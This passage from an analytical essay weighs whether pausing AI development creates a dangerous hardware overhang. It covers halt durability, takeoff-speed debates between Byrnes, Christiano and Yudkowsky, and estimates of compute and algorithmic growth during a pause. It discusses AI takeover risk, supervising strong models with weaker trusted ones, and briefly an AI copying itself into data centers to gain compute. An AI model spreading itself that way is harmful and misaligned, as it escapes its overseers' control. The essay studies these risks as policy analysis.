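A defender of the halt agreed, but replied that a world able to choose a smooth takeoff can choose it later too. A coalition strong enough to stop everyone could gradually raise a limit on training instead of removing it, so that developers use up the spare hardware over time. Scher and colleagues allow for this. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a strong alignment field with years of success and a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution.

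An opponent of pauses in the 2023 debate similarly thought society might hesitate to lift a long pause, or lift it very slowly, because everyone could see the jump coming.

The reply works only if somebody is still in control when the halt ends. Over thirty years, the leaders who made the agreement would be voted out or die, and the balance of power between countries would shift. Hidden data centers might become harder to find, and small experiments that inspectors missed might make AI software more efficient. Supporters of a controlled takeoff said that such agreements often collapsed in their war games.

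*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of a plan for controlled takeoff from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If that risk stayed the same each decade, about one agreement in eight would survive thirty years intact. If the risk were 20% a decade, about half would. These are rough judgments, and the risk could fall as inspectors gained experience or rise as political interest faded.

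A breakdown in cooperation would be bad for a controlled takeoff too. Its models would probably be stronger by then than under a delay, and they would lose the supervision that their safety depends on. Its backers claim that they would have done more useful safety work by that point.

The Plan A co-author still thinks that even a crude slowdown would probably be better than none. The essay puts the chance of what the co-author calls a great future at 20% without a slowdown, 50% with ten years of harsh compute limits that make no exceptions for safety research, and 95% with a well-executed Plan A. The co-author also warns that a badly timed or badly run pause can be worse than nothing, because it uses up political support and adds chips that would speed a later takeoff. That is a reason to worry about how governments would run a pause, but it does not come close to justifying faster AI development.

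### If automation comes in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its researchers describe as a rough note, compares worlds with early and late takeoffs more broadly. It considers three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research and development. The researchers wanted to decide when people who want AI to go well should spend their effort, but the scenarios also bear on whether delay makes AI safer. In the table, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

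| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current American front-runner | Probably American, possibly Chinese | American or Chinese, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Rapid and mostly driven by software | Probably slower | Probably slowest |
| Society beforehand | Limited use of AI outside software | A decade of wider use | Deep integration |
| One researcher's estimate of the risk of a coup in the US, if the US dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
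| The same researcher's estimate of the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Forethought expects a slower takeoff on longer timelines, the opposite of what the overhang argument predicts, for two reasons. First, three feedback loops could drive an intelligence explosion: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. Software is probably the quickest of these and the first that AI will automate. If no explosion has happened by 2045, better software was probably not enough, so the slower work of building chips would set the pace. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, progress will be slow both before and during takeoff.

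Both reasons concern worlds where AI is late because it is hard to build, and a treaty does not make AI research harder. If software improvements alone could have caused an intelligence explosion in 2027, they could probably still cause one after a pause that ended in 2045, when more hardware would be available. Forethought's expectation of a slower takeoff therefore supports patience during a natural slowdown much better than it supports an imposed pause. Even for a natural slowdown, that expectation assumes that progress consists of many small improvements and that no single missing idea is holding it up.

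The benefits of the extra years depend less on why AI was late. By 2035 or 2045 the world would have had eight or eighteen more years of work in fields such as cybersecurity, mathematics and philosophy. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, eight more years would make it between two and six times as large, unless it lost its money or sense of purpose. Governments would also have had longer to notice the risk and start spending to reduce it.

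People would also have had time to get used to AI. Officials might make better decisions with its help, and biologists might build better defenses against engineered diseases. Others would use the same systems to spread misinformation or design weapons, so Forethought expects only a modest net benefit. A pause could provide much of this benefit if it let people keep using existing models, as the pause MIRI proposes would.

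A slower takeoff would also leave time to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which Forethought considers the most viable way to prevent an AI takeover. So if an overhang made a late takeoff faster, it would weaken one of the main reasons to think a late takeoff is safer.

Overall, Forethought thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines. Its main reservation is that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's models acquire a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing, while a later approach might start from something like strategy games and not give models that understanding.

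Avoiding takeover does not guarantee a good future, and here Forethought found less advantage in waiting. Two researchers estimated how good the future would be if people stayed in control of AI, allowing for coups, other catastrophes and bad values. They rated the 2035 case about 30 to 50% better than the 2027 case and 55 to 90% better than the 2045 case. The fall after 2035 came mainly from China's growing influence, and also from more years of exposure to war and engineered pandemics. The researchers warned that on another day they might easily have ranked the earliest date first, so the estimates are a weak basis for choosing a date.

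### What the quiet years have to achieve

Delay can be safer only if people use the time well. According to The Indian Express, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports a short pause better than a long one.

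Belrose's doubts about quiet years rest partly on the view in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* raises the related worry that if a long pause had come before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have had to throw away most of the work they did during it.

MIRI has a partial answer, because it does not expect today's researchers to solve the problem, however long they have. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a halt cannot be permanent. They hope it will last until biotechnology has produced much more intelligent people, who could get superintelligence right on the first attempt. Such people would be useful whatever kind of AI they faced, but the halt would have to last several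 decades, and long halts are the most likely to fail.

Safety research can also add to the overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people studying existing language models might learn enough to build far more efficient ones well before they learned enough to align them. Scher and colleagues would ban much research on AI algorithms to prevent this, at the risk of slowing alignment research too. If a pause allows such research, the resulting knowledge could make the final systems safer, but a defector could also use it to build them sooner.

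The other requirement is that the restraint should not end suddenly. A pause by the United States alone would last only until China caught up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take around six months. An international halt could last longer, but its members might abandon it if they discovered a secret project. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose to race, they would have all the hardware accumulated during the halt and strong reasons to move quickly.

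## Breakthrough after a plateau: the argument and the continuity reply

The natural plateau that worried Shulman and Sandberg in 2010 could still happen, and chips would pile up during it if companies found their existing models worth running. But hardly anything in AI worked well in 2010. Today, anyone who expects a late breakthrough has to explain what current models lack and why a large, well-funded field has not found it.

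### The missing idea

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, gives a full recent version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much computing power and training developers add. In his view, they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and developers compensate for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

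Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and Byrnes thinks it starts out almost blank and learns. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to add to them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. So at least one very powerful way of learning is still undiscovered.

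Byrnes guesses that, after the breakthrough, something like one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models in 2022. If so, the world probably already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems at human speed. He thinks the breakthrough is probably 5 to 25 years away, but says nobody knows.

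Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be at most about 30 person-years of research away. *AI 2027*, a scenario built on language models, puts the same distance at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects this last stretch to take two years at most, and possibly only a week if a single training run goes from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

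Language models became useful early because they imitated human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Few people would notice or fund it until it could do something that language models could not, and by then most of the work would be done. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep it short of superintelligence would also have kept it from being useful at all.

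This takeoff does not depend on AI improving itself. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that the speed at which intelligence grows equals the effort people or machines put into improving it, divided by how hard that is. People who expect a takeoff from language models usually think that the difficulty is high and rising but that the effort will rise even faster. Byrnes thinks ordinary effort will be enough, because the difficulty will be low once the key idea is found.

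### Fuel without a fire

Byrnes treats language models as a lesser problem than what comes after them. A reader who commented on Forethought's essay on Plan A in July 2026 connected the two more closely. The essay had compared the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The reader saw no fire approaching, because current models learn deep skills too slowly, but argued that a fire would be much more dangerous now than ten years ago because those models are funding the chips. The reader thought language models might eventually start the fire, but at an unpredictable time and perhaps not much sooner than human researchers with the same chips would.

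The slowness comes from how models learn. A model can use facts in the text in front of it, but it cannot learn to play chess well by reading its own notes. Developers have to retrain it on many practice problems with answers a computer can check, and they usually do this when they prepare the next model. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that cannot go faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. If learning new skills takes up a fifth of a research project and goes at human speed, a model that does everything else 100 times as fast finishes the project less than five times as fast.

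Another commenter thought the models might already be good enough at reading technical work and generating ideas to design a successor without this weakness. That is possible, but the July commenter doubted that current methods could improve enough to make models that superhuman at inventing things far outside their training. The July commenter thought governments should worry most about chips and the factories that make them, because the danger grows with the stock of chips, regardless of who has the breakthrough idea.

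### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

The main objection to a sudden breakthrough comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will therefore build a slightly less capable one, which will already transform the world. By his test, world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

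Money is part of the reason. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform the world, and made huge profits in the meantime. Developers also want useful systems, so if an ability is very valuable, they will pay a lot for a crude form of it as soon as one is possible.

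A discussion in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* applied this reasoning to overhangs. It began with another way a jump might happen, in which an AI that could break into a data center might copy itself there and use the extra computing power to break into better-defended ones. If its chance of success is below some threshold, somebody catches it early, and above that threshold it may keep spreading. One participant replied that spare hardware has no such threshold. For any AI that becomes very capable by using spare hardware, there should be a slightly earlier AI, with somewhat worse algorithms or training data, that uses the same hardware and becomes somewhat less capable.

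Suppose a plateau leaves a thousand times more compute than existing methods can use well. A new method appears, and its first version can use ten times as much compute as before. Four months later an improved version can use a hundred times as much, and four months after that, the final version uses all of it. Effective use of compute has grown very fast, a thousandfold in less than a year. But people had eight months' warning from the first version, and they saw two weaker systems at work before the final one arrived.

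Another participant objected that this chain has a gap. If the slightly earlier AI comes before the crucial insight, it cannot use the spare hardware, and if it comes after, it already has the sudden advantage. The objection holds if the insight arrives all at once, but not if it arrives in parts that each help. The dispute therefore depends on which way such insights arrive.

### Thresholds

Replying to Christiano's essay in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker version usually exists first but denied that its effects must be nearly as large. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so the neutron population changes by a factor of kⁿ over n generations. With k at 0.999, ten thousand generations shrink the population about 22,000-fold,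 and with k at 1.001 they increase it about 22,000-fold. The almost-critical reactor that existed an hour before the working one was nearly identical to it but of little use.

AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold. Progress dies out if each improvement makes possible less than one further improvement of the same size, and compounds if it makes possible more than one. But the speed also depends on how long each generation lasts. Neutron generations take a tiny fraction of a second, while ten thousand week-long research cycles would take more than 190 years. The reactor shows how a small change in design can decide whether growth occurs at all, but it gives little indication of how fast that growth would be.

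Defenders of continuity also have a reply specific to self-improvement. AI should take over research from people at about the time it matches them at research. It should then make progress about as fast as people did, because if it could go much faster, it would have taken over earlier. This reply is persuasive if AI improves gradually, but not if one idea takes it from poor at research to better than anyone.

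Yudkowsky again cites the human brain as evidence that such ideas exist. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, not usefulness, and that skills like engineering appeared as a side effect. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects them to find partial versions of it on the way.

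Astral Codex Ten describes how Davidson, who wrote the three-year takeoff model, considered a stronger form of Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose evolution had been selecting for speed and had produced cheetahs and falcons before accidentally producing humans, who are slow but build cars and rockets. That would look like a leap even in the quality under selection. Davidson judged this sort of evidence two to three times as likely in a world where a new technique could improve AI enormously within a few months as in a world where it could not. Someone who gave the first world a 5% chance should raise that to between 10 and 14%. The update is modest, but Davidson's model does not include this possibility, so its smooth curves are not evidence against it.

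Evolution is another reason to doubt that the brain's method is all or nothing. It can only keep changes that help immediately, so it must have reached the human brain through many steps that were each useful. One of Byrnes's readers made this point, and another replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder ones that worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that moves until the last piece is in place. People trying to copy the brain are like the person copying the engine, and they may also find the parts in a different order than evolution did.

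Another critic replying to Byrnes expected the new method to work badly at first and to need a huge cluster. The critic argued that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have used far more hardware to train a system that automates much of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, making it part of the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that the combination would beat language models alone, because he thinks a habit of copying people would interfere with understanding.

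The same critic disputed the comparison with AlphaZero, which passed through the human range less abruptly than Byrnes suggests. Going from a skilled player (about two standard deviations above the middle of the field) to a clearly superhuman one (about seven and a half) took roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI that matches top human experts, the critic expected each tenfold increase in compute to add only 1.2 standard deviations of skill. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

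An increase of that size would normally take years of chip production, which is a good reason to expect a gradual takeoff. A large stock of chips weakens that reason, because a small project could go from ten chips to 100,000, a 10,000-fold increase, as soon as it could rent them. The stock therefore matters most if Byrnes is partly wrong and the new method needs a lot of compute. If he is entirely right, one graphics card is enough to reach superintelligence, and the stock determines only how many copies can run.

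Christiano has suggested that, if progress is gradual, well-behaved AI systems could use up the world's "free energy" (unsecured chips, untaken profits and unfixed weaknesses) before a superintelligence appears. Byrnes replies that free energy depends on who is looking for it. A world full of mediocre AI systems would have taken every opportunity that mediocre systems can see, and a much better one would find plenty more. He would expect the same result after five intermediate steps as after two, since at least one step would still be enormous.

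### When a true jump follows

Together, the two arguments give fairly exact conditions for a discontinuity. The stock of hardware must be much larger than the first working version of the new idea needs. The idea must be nearly useless in partial form, so that no weaker system can use the hardware first. And the idea must have few people looking for it.

The first systems would be few without the stock of hardware, and they would not come as a surprise if a partial version had worked earlier. The number of people looking for the idea also matters. A crowded field would probably find it early in the plateau, before much hardware had piled up, and would spend heavily to run a barely working version on a large cluster. In a neglected field nobody spends that money, so the first version outsiders see may already be very good.

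Suppose language models stop improving at open-ended work in 2028, but their revenue from routine office work pays for new data centers. By 2036, a team of ten is working on a four-part learning algorithm modeled on the cortex. With only three parts, language models do better at everything the algorithm can learn, so no company has copied it, and the team uses only ten rented chips. Then the team adds the fourth part, and within weeks the system is as good as an excellent scientist.

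If each chip runs one copy, the team has the equivalent of ten tireless scientists, which would be remarkable but would not change the world overnight. If the team then gets 100,000 of the chips that had been doing office work, it has 100,000 scientists, and nobody outside has ever seen a weaker version. The story depends on the system being far less capable without the fourth part. If three parts had been enough for a system half as good, a large company would probably have built it in 2033, and everyone would have known what was coming.

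OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is a real case that does not meet the conditions. OpenAI trained this language model, by rewarding correct answers, to reason at length before replying. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about how soon powerful AI will arrive, took o1's release as a sign that leading laboratories will change their methods when the old ones bring diminishing returns.

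The large laboratories already had plenty of chips for the new method, but partial versions of it had already worked. Researchers had been getting better answers for some time just by asking models to reason step by step, and more training or thinking time brought further gains. Every major developer was interested, and several released similar models within months. Progress sped up in a way that anyone could follow, as Christiano would have predicted.

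It is harder to say whether AI as a whole is a crowded field. Many people work on language models, while far fewer are trying to extract a learning algorithm from the cortex. Christiano's argument is stronger, and Byrnes's weaker, the more quickly researchers would recognize a promising idea and move to it.

### Has anything stalled?

The idea of a plateau fitted the evidence in 2010 but is harder to defend in late 2026. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from 2025, predicted that even GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements in convenience and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are also improving faster than before,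 according to METR's analysis of OpenAI's data.

According to the same forecast, training models to reason would not help much outside fields where answers are easy to check. That part has proved more accurate. Many of the most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test the answer, and progress on open-ended work has been less striking.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to explain how a large field could miss a simple idea. He observed that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the question. The episode supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved, but it fits poorly with his prediction that language models would remain helpful tools, like programming libraries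 and search engines.

His position is compatible with AI continuing to improve, however. In June 2026 he regretted using the word "plateau" for his view of language models. He noted that chess programs keep beating their predecessors, but nobody expects one to take over the world. He predicts a lasting gap in certain abilities. His example of a missing ability is writing a business plan, founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

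If a stall that fits this picture happened now, scores on checkable tasks would keep rising and companies would keep earning money, but for years no model would learn a deep new skill on the job or run a long project without people stepping in. AI researchers would make experiments cheaper and more numerous without finding what was missing. Developers would try the alternatives they already knew about, and none would work. Several years of this would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view, but a few months would be almost no evidence.

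Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) expects any plateau to be short. If scaling stopped working, it argues, the laboratories would spend a few months trying the many proposals they already have, and progress would resume from where it left off at about the old rate. It also uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to estimate how soon a really new approach might come. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance that the next one is still more than t years away is a/(a + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years. Modern deep learning is about sixteen years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an idea as important as that within about five years.

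The rule is crude, and the claim that progress would resume at the old rate assumes that someone has already invented the replacement. But the essay concedes part of the overhang argument. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the essay notes that this scaling has now happened. Any laboratory willing to bet on a new idea could therefore give it an enormous amount of compute at once.

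The size of the overhang depends mainly on how long the stall lasts. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, it would increase by about a third during a three-month stall and nearly 400-fold during a five-year one. Companies might well slow their purchases if their models stopped improving, so the 400-fold figure is probably too high.

AI's growing part in research makes a long stall less likely. As Astral Codex Ten noted in its account of Davidson's model, if a great leap is possible, people will reach it sooner when AI is already speeding up their work. Fleets of AI researchers could also explore neglected ideas that no company would pay people to pursue, so the search would no longer be small. They might fail at this if they are good at following known methods but poor at inventing new ones, as Byrnes and the July commenter expect. A dangerous plateau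 therefore requires models that are good enough to keep money coming in for years but unable to find the idea that would replace them.

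## Do compute and algorithms keep improving during a pause?

An overhang forms only if the inputs to AI progress keep growing while the best models do not. Supporters of a pause doubt that the inputs would keep growing. They expect developers who cannot train bigger models to buy fewer chips, which would give manufacturers less reason to design better ones, and they expect investors and talented graduates to go elsewhere. Critics reply that people want AI chips for many things besides training the next frontier model. Customers would keep using existing AI models, and Nvidia began as a maker of graphics cards for video games. They add that governments would probably cap only the largest training runs and leave other research alone.

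### Chips

A pause would affect the supply of chips only after a lag, because companies settle the design of a new chip years before they sell it, and factories and data centers take a long time to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost at once, but that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data center for them, two years to upgrade a chip factory and four to five years to build a new one. Each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds roughly a year to the wait.

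Epoch AI concluded that growth in compute would soon slow even without a pause. If the trend at the time had continued, a developer would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by about 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. So far, the world's computing capacity has kept growing about 3.3-fold a year.

Because lead times are long, capacity would keep rising for a year or two after developers stopped ordering, as builders finished the projects they had begun. But if the pause lasted long enough for manufacturers to cancel new factories, the missing capacity would take years to build. Nearly all the chips due during a one-year pause would still arrive, while the supply during a ten-year pause would depend on how many other customers wanted them.

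*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a developer might report its use of compute, with 64% going to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. If a real company divided its chips this way, halting all such research would free about two thirds of them, and customer use would have to grow more than fourfold to absorb them. This is conceivable in a shortage like that of 2026. Capping the largest training runs would free far fewer chips, because developers use most of their research compute for smaller experiments.

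Installed chips also age and fail, but this matters little at first because most of them are new. When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of it. Suppose chips last five years and a three-year pause begins now. If purchases kept growing at today's rate, capacity would increase 36-fold by the end of the pause. If buyers added only as much capacity each year as they did last year, the total would triple. If they halved their purchases every year, capacity would grow by about half, and if they bought nothing, it would shrink by about a tenth.

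The stock of chips would grow far less even if buyers merely stopped increasing their purchases each year, so supporters of a pause do not need to show that buyers would lose interest in AI. But old chips would still have value, as the rising rents for H100s in 2026 suggest.

### Money and people

One critic of pauses expected companies' willingness to pay for a single training run to double with each year of a pause, because the economic value of AI would become increasingly obvious. Existing models would keep earning money, but investors find out whether a bigger model is worth its cost by seeing it sell. Epoch AI expects them to raise spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns at each step, because a thousandfold jump could waste trillions of dollars. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data center already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When Altman tried to raise $7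 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

During a pause, developers have no larger models to sell, so investors cannot check whether larger models would bring in enough revenue to justify further scaling. A developer could come out of a long pause with plenty of cash and still struggle to find backers for a training run a thousand times larger than its last.

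Skilled people would probably respond to a pause more slowly than investors. Another participant in the debate thought a pause would deter newcomers only if it lasted at least five years and people generally expected it to continue. People already in the field might leave sooner, since AI Impacts notes that progress helps a laboratory recruit and keep researchers. Those who stayed would also get out of practice at very large training runs, and new graduates could not make up for that.

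### How much algorithms depend on compute

A cap on training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress less than it would slow anything else, since researchers could keep experimenting below the cap. The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years. That is roughly threefold a year, so each year a developer needed only a third as much compute to reach the same performance. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

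Researchers find some algorithmic improvements by thinking and others by running experiments on many chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as limited only by compute. It measures AI by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a system completes half the time.

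In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. That factor rises faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and more slowly as new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the result is simple, and with the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues give it comes to:

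growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute

The 0.45 is the effect of more training compute when algorithms stay the same. The 0.95 is how much algorithms improve for each unit of growth in compute. Algorithms therefore account for almost half of all progress, but they would stop improving if compute stopped growing. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast.

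Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family have nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, each doubling of compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same proportion in both families. This roughly held over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% after correcting for the fact that the Llama models were all trained on the same body of text.

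The test includes only two families, and the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. It also does not cover the assumption that matters most for a pause, which is that algorithms improve only as fast as researchers get more compute for experiments.

In 2025, OpenAI's spending plans implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Under the model, that slowdown means AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the results for the largest models hint, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

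All of this assumes there is no software-driven intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers makes little difference to the result. If OpenAI's staff kept growing about 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems could add research labor much faster, and if labor can substitute for experiments, progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Recent evidence points that way, because OpenAI's base models have been improving faster than before while world computing capacity has grown at roughly its old rate.

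Past discoveries also suggest that compute matters less than the model assumes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. All of them went into Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could still have developed half of them even under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithms dramatically. However, the compute used to develop the more demanding improvements has doubled every year, so small experiments may yield a smaller share of future improvements.

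*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) helps explain why some ideas need big experiments and others do not. It compares the transformer with the LSTM, the design the transformer replaced. The transformer needs about 8 times less compute to reach a modest standard of text prediction, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. The gain from Adam, a popular procedure for adjusting a model during training, is about the same at every scale. Researchers limited to small runs would therefore measure an improvement like Adam correctly but underrate one like the transformer, and might drop it.

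DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that algorithms can advance under restrictions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the model came close to the frontier even though its developers worked under hardware constraints. But they could learn from what richer laboratories had already done. In a pause that covered everyone, developers would have no one ahead of them to learn from.

Under a cap on training runs, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly, and laboratories would accumulate ideas tested only on small models. Some of these would fail at full size. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still expect a significant overhang if developers limit how good their pretrained models may be but keep working on algorithms. Anyone who broke the limit could use the stored ideas to catch up quickly, and spies or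 rivals might get them before that.

### The old rate or the old trend

Laboratories may not be able to use the accumulated compute and better algorithms as soon as a pause ends. Two simple models that AI Impacts proposed in 2023 mark the extremes. Suppose capability rises by one step a year and a pause holds it at step 4 for three years. If laboratories return to the old trend, they soon jump to step 7, and the pause has no lasting effect on how far they get. If progress resumes at its old rate, they reach step 5 a year after the pause ends and stay three steps behind the old trend permanently.

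Capability would return fully to the old trend only if it depended solely on the chips, algorithms and money available at the time. AI Impacts asks how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. It would almost certainly have been much weaker than GPT-4, because the algorithms were worse and developers had not yet learned from training the models in between. Epoch AI makes the similar point that it is useful to see how a method behaves with more compute before committing to a much larger run. A laboratory that had missed three years of runs would probably have to train models of some intermediate sizes first.

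It could do them faster than one a year, though. The old rate of progress partly reflected the wait for new chips, money and ideas, and some of these would already be available after a pause, so the truth lies between the two models.

Other losses would also keep progress after a pause closer to its old rate. New models bring a laboratory revenue, investment, staff, data on how people use AI, and tools that speed up research. A laboratory that trains no new models gets less of all these, so AI Impacts considers a full recovery even less realistic than the need for experience alone would suggest. One effect works in the opposite direction, because frightening new abilities can turn the public and governments against AI, and developers would avoid that backlash during a pause.

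The effect of a pause also depends on what it bans. If laboratories learn mainly from training models, a ban on releasing new ones would reduce their revenue but let them keep gaining most of the same experience. A ban on training would take away that experience, though they would still earn income from existing models. AI Impacts doubts that laboratories could make up for the lost training runs by moving people and money to algorithms, since they presumably had no reason to neglect algorithms before.

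A team would forget almost nothing in six weeks, so progress should return close to the old trend after a short pause. After ten years, most of the people who had trained a frontier model would have moved on, so the old rate of progress would predict progress better than the old trend, at least until the new teams gained some experience.

### What three years would store up

One critic of pauses calculated how much larger a training run could be after a three-year pause. Nvidia's newest gaming card ran AI models about four times as well as the one before it, so three more generations would bring a 64-fold improvement (4 × 4 × 4). Algorithms improve at least as fast, which adds another factor of 64. If companies' willingness to spend also doubled each year, that would add a factor of 8. Together, these would allow a training run about 32,000 times larger, a jump the critic called risky regardless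 of one's views on alignment research.

The hardware figure is too high. Nvidia took more than two years to replace that card, so a three-year pause would bring one or two new generations, not three. The critic's figures for chips and spending together also imply that compute grows eightfold a year, far above the 3.3-fold growth in world capacity. At the measured rate, the critic's 512 (64 × 8) becomes 36. The algorithms figure, fourfold a year, is close to the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues of about 3.5-fold, which gives 43 over three years. On current trends, the total is about 1,500 (36 × 43).

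That total would shrink further if the pause reduced investment in chips or slowed work on algorithms. The table shows several scenarios, and its capacity figures assume chips last five years. For each total, the last column shows how long developers would need to make the same gain at today's rates.

| What happens during the three years | Compute | Algorithms | Total | Equal to normal progress of |
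|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve at today's rates | 36 | 43 | 1,500 | 3 years |
| Chip purchases stay flat, algorithms improve at today's rate | 3 | 43 | 130 | 2 years |
| Chip purchases stay flat, algorithms lose half their gains | 3 | 6.5 | 20 | 1.2 years |
| Chip purchases stay flat, algorithms follow compute as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 3 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 10 months |
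| Chip purchases halve every year, algorithms follow compute | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 months |

The third row is based on Barnett's finding that half of past innovations needed little compute, and on the assumption that these contributed as much as the others. The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because algorithmic progress would take a while to slow down after compute growth did.

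If a cap applied only to the largest runs, an outcome between the first two rows seems most likely. Chip purchases would probably keep rising for at least the first year, as customers took up existing models and builders finished their projects. The bottom rows describe a much broader halt, or a plateau that scared off investors. Even the first row shows only the progress that developers would have made in those three years without a pause, though a pause can compress that progress into a shorter time.

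Uncertainty about algorithms affects the result more than anything else. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year. If compute kept growing at today's rate for three years, the combined gain from compute and algorithms would be anywhere from about 270-fold to nearly two-million-fold.

A single developer might also increase the compute for its next training run by more than world capacity grows. The final training run usually takes a small part of a developer's research compute (Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth in one of their calculations), and the developer could raise that share to half, though it could do so without a pause too.

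### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a small test of these ideas. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment first. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

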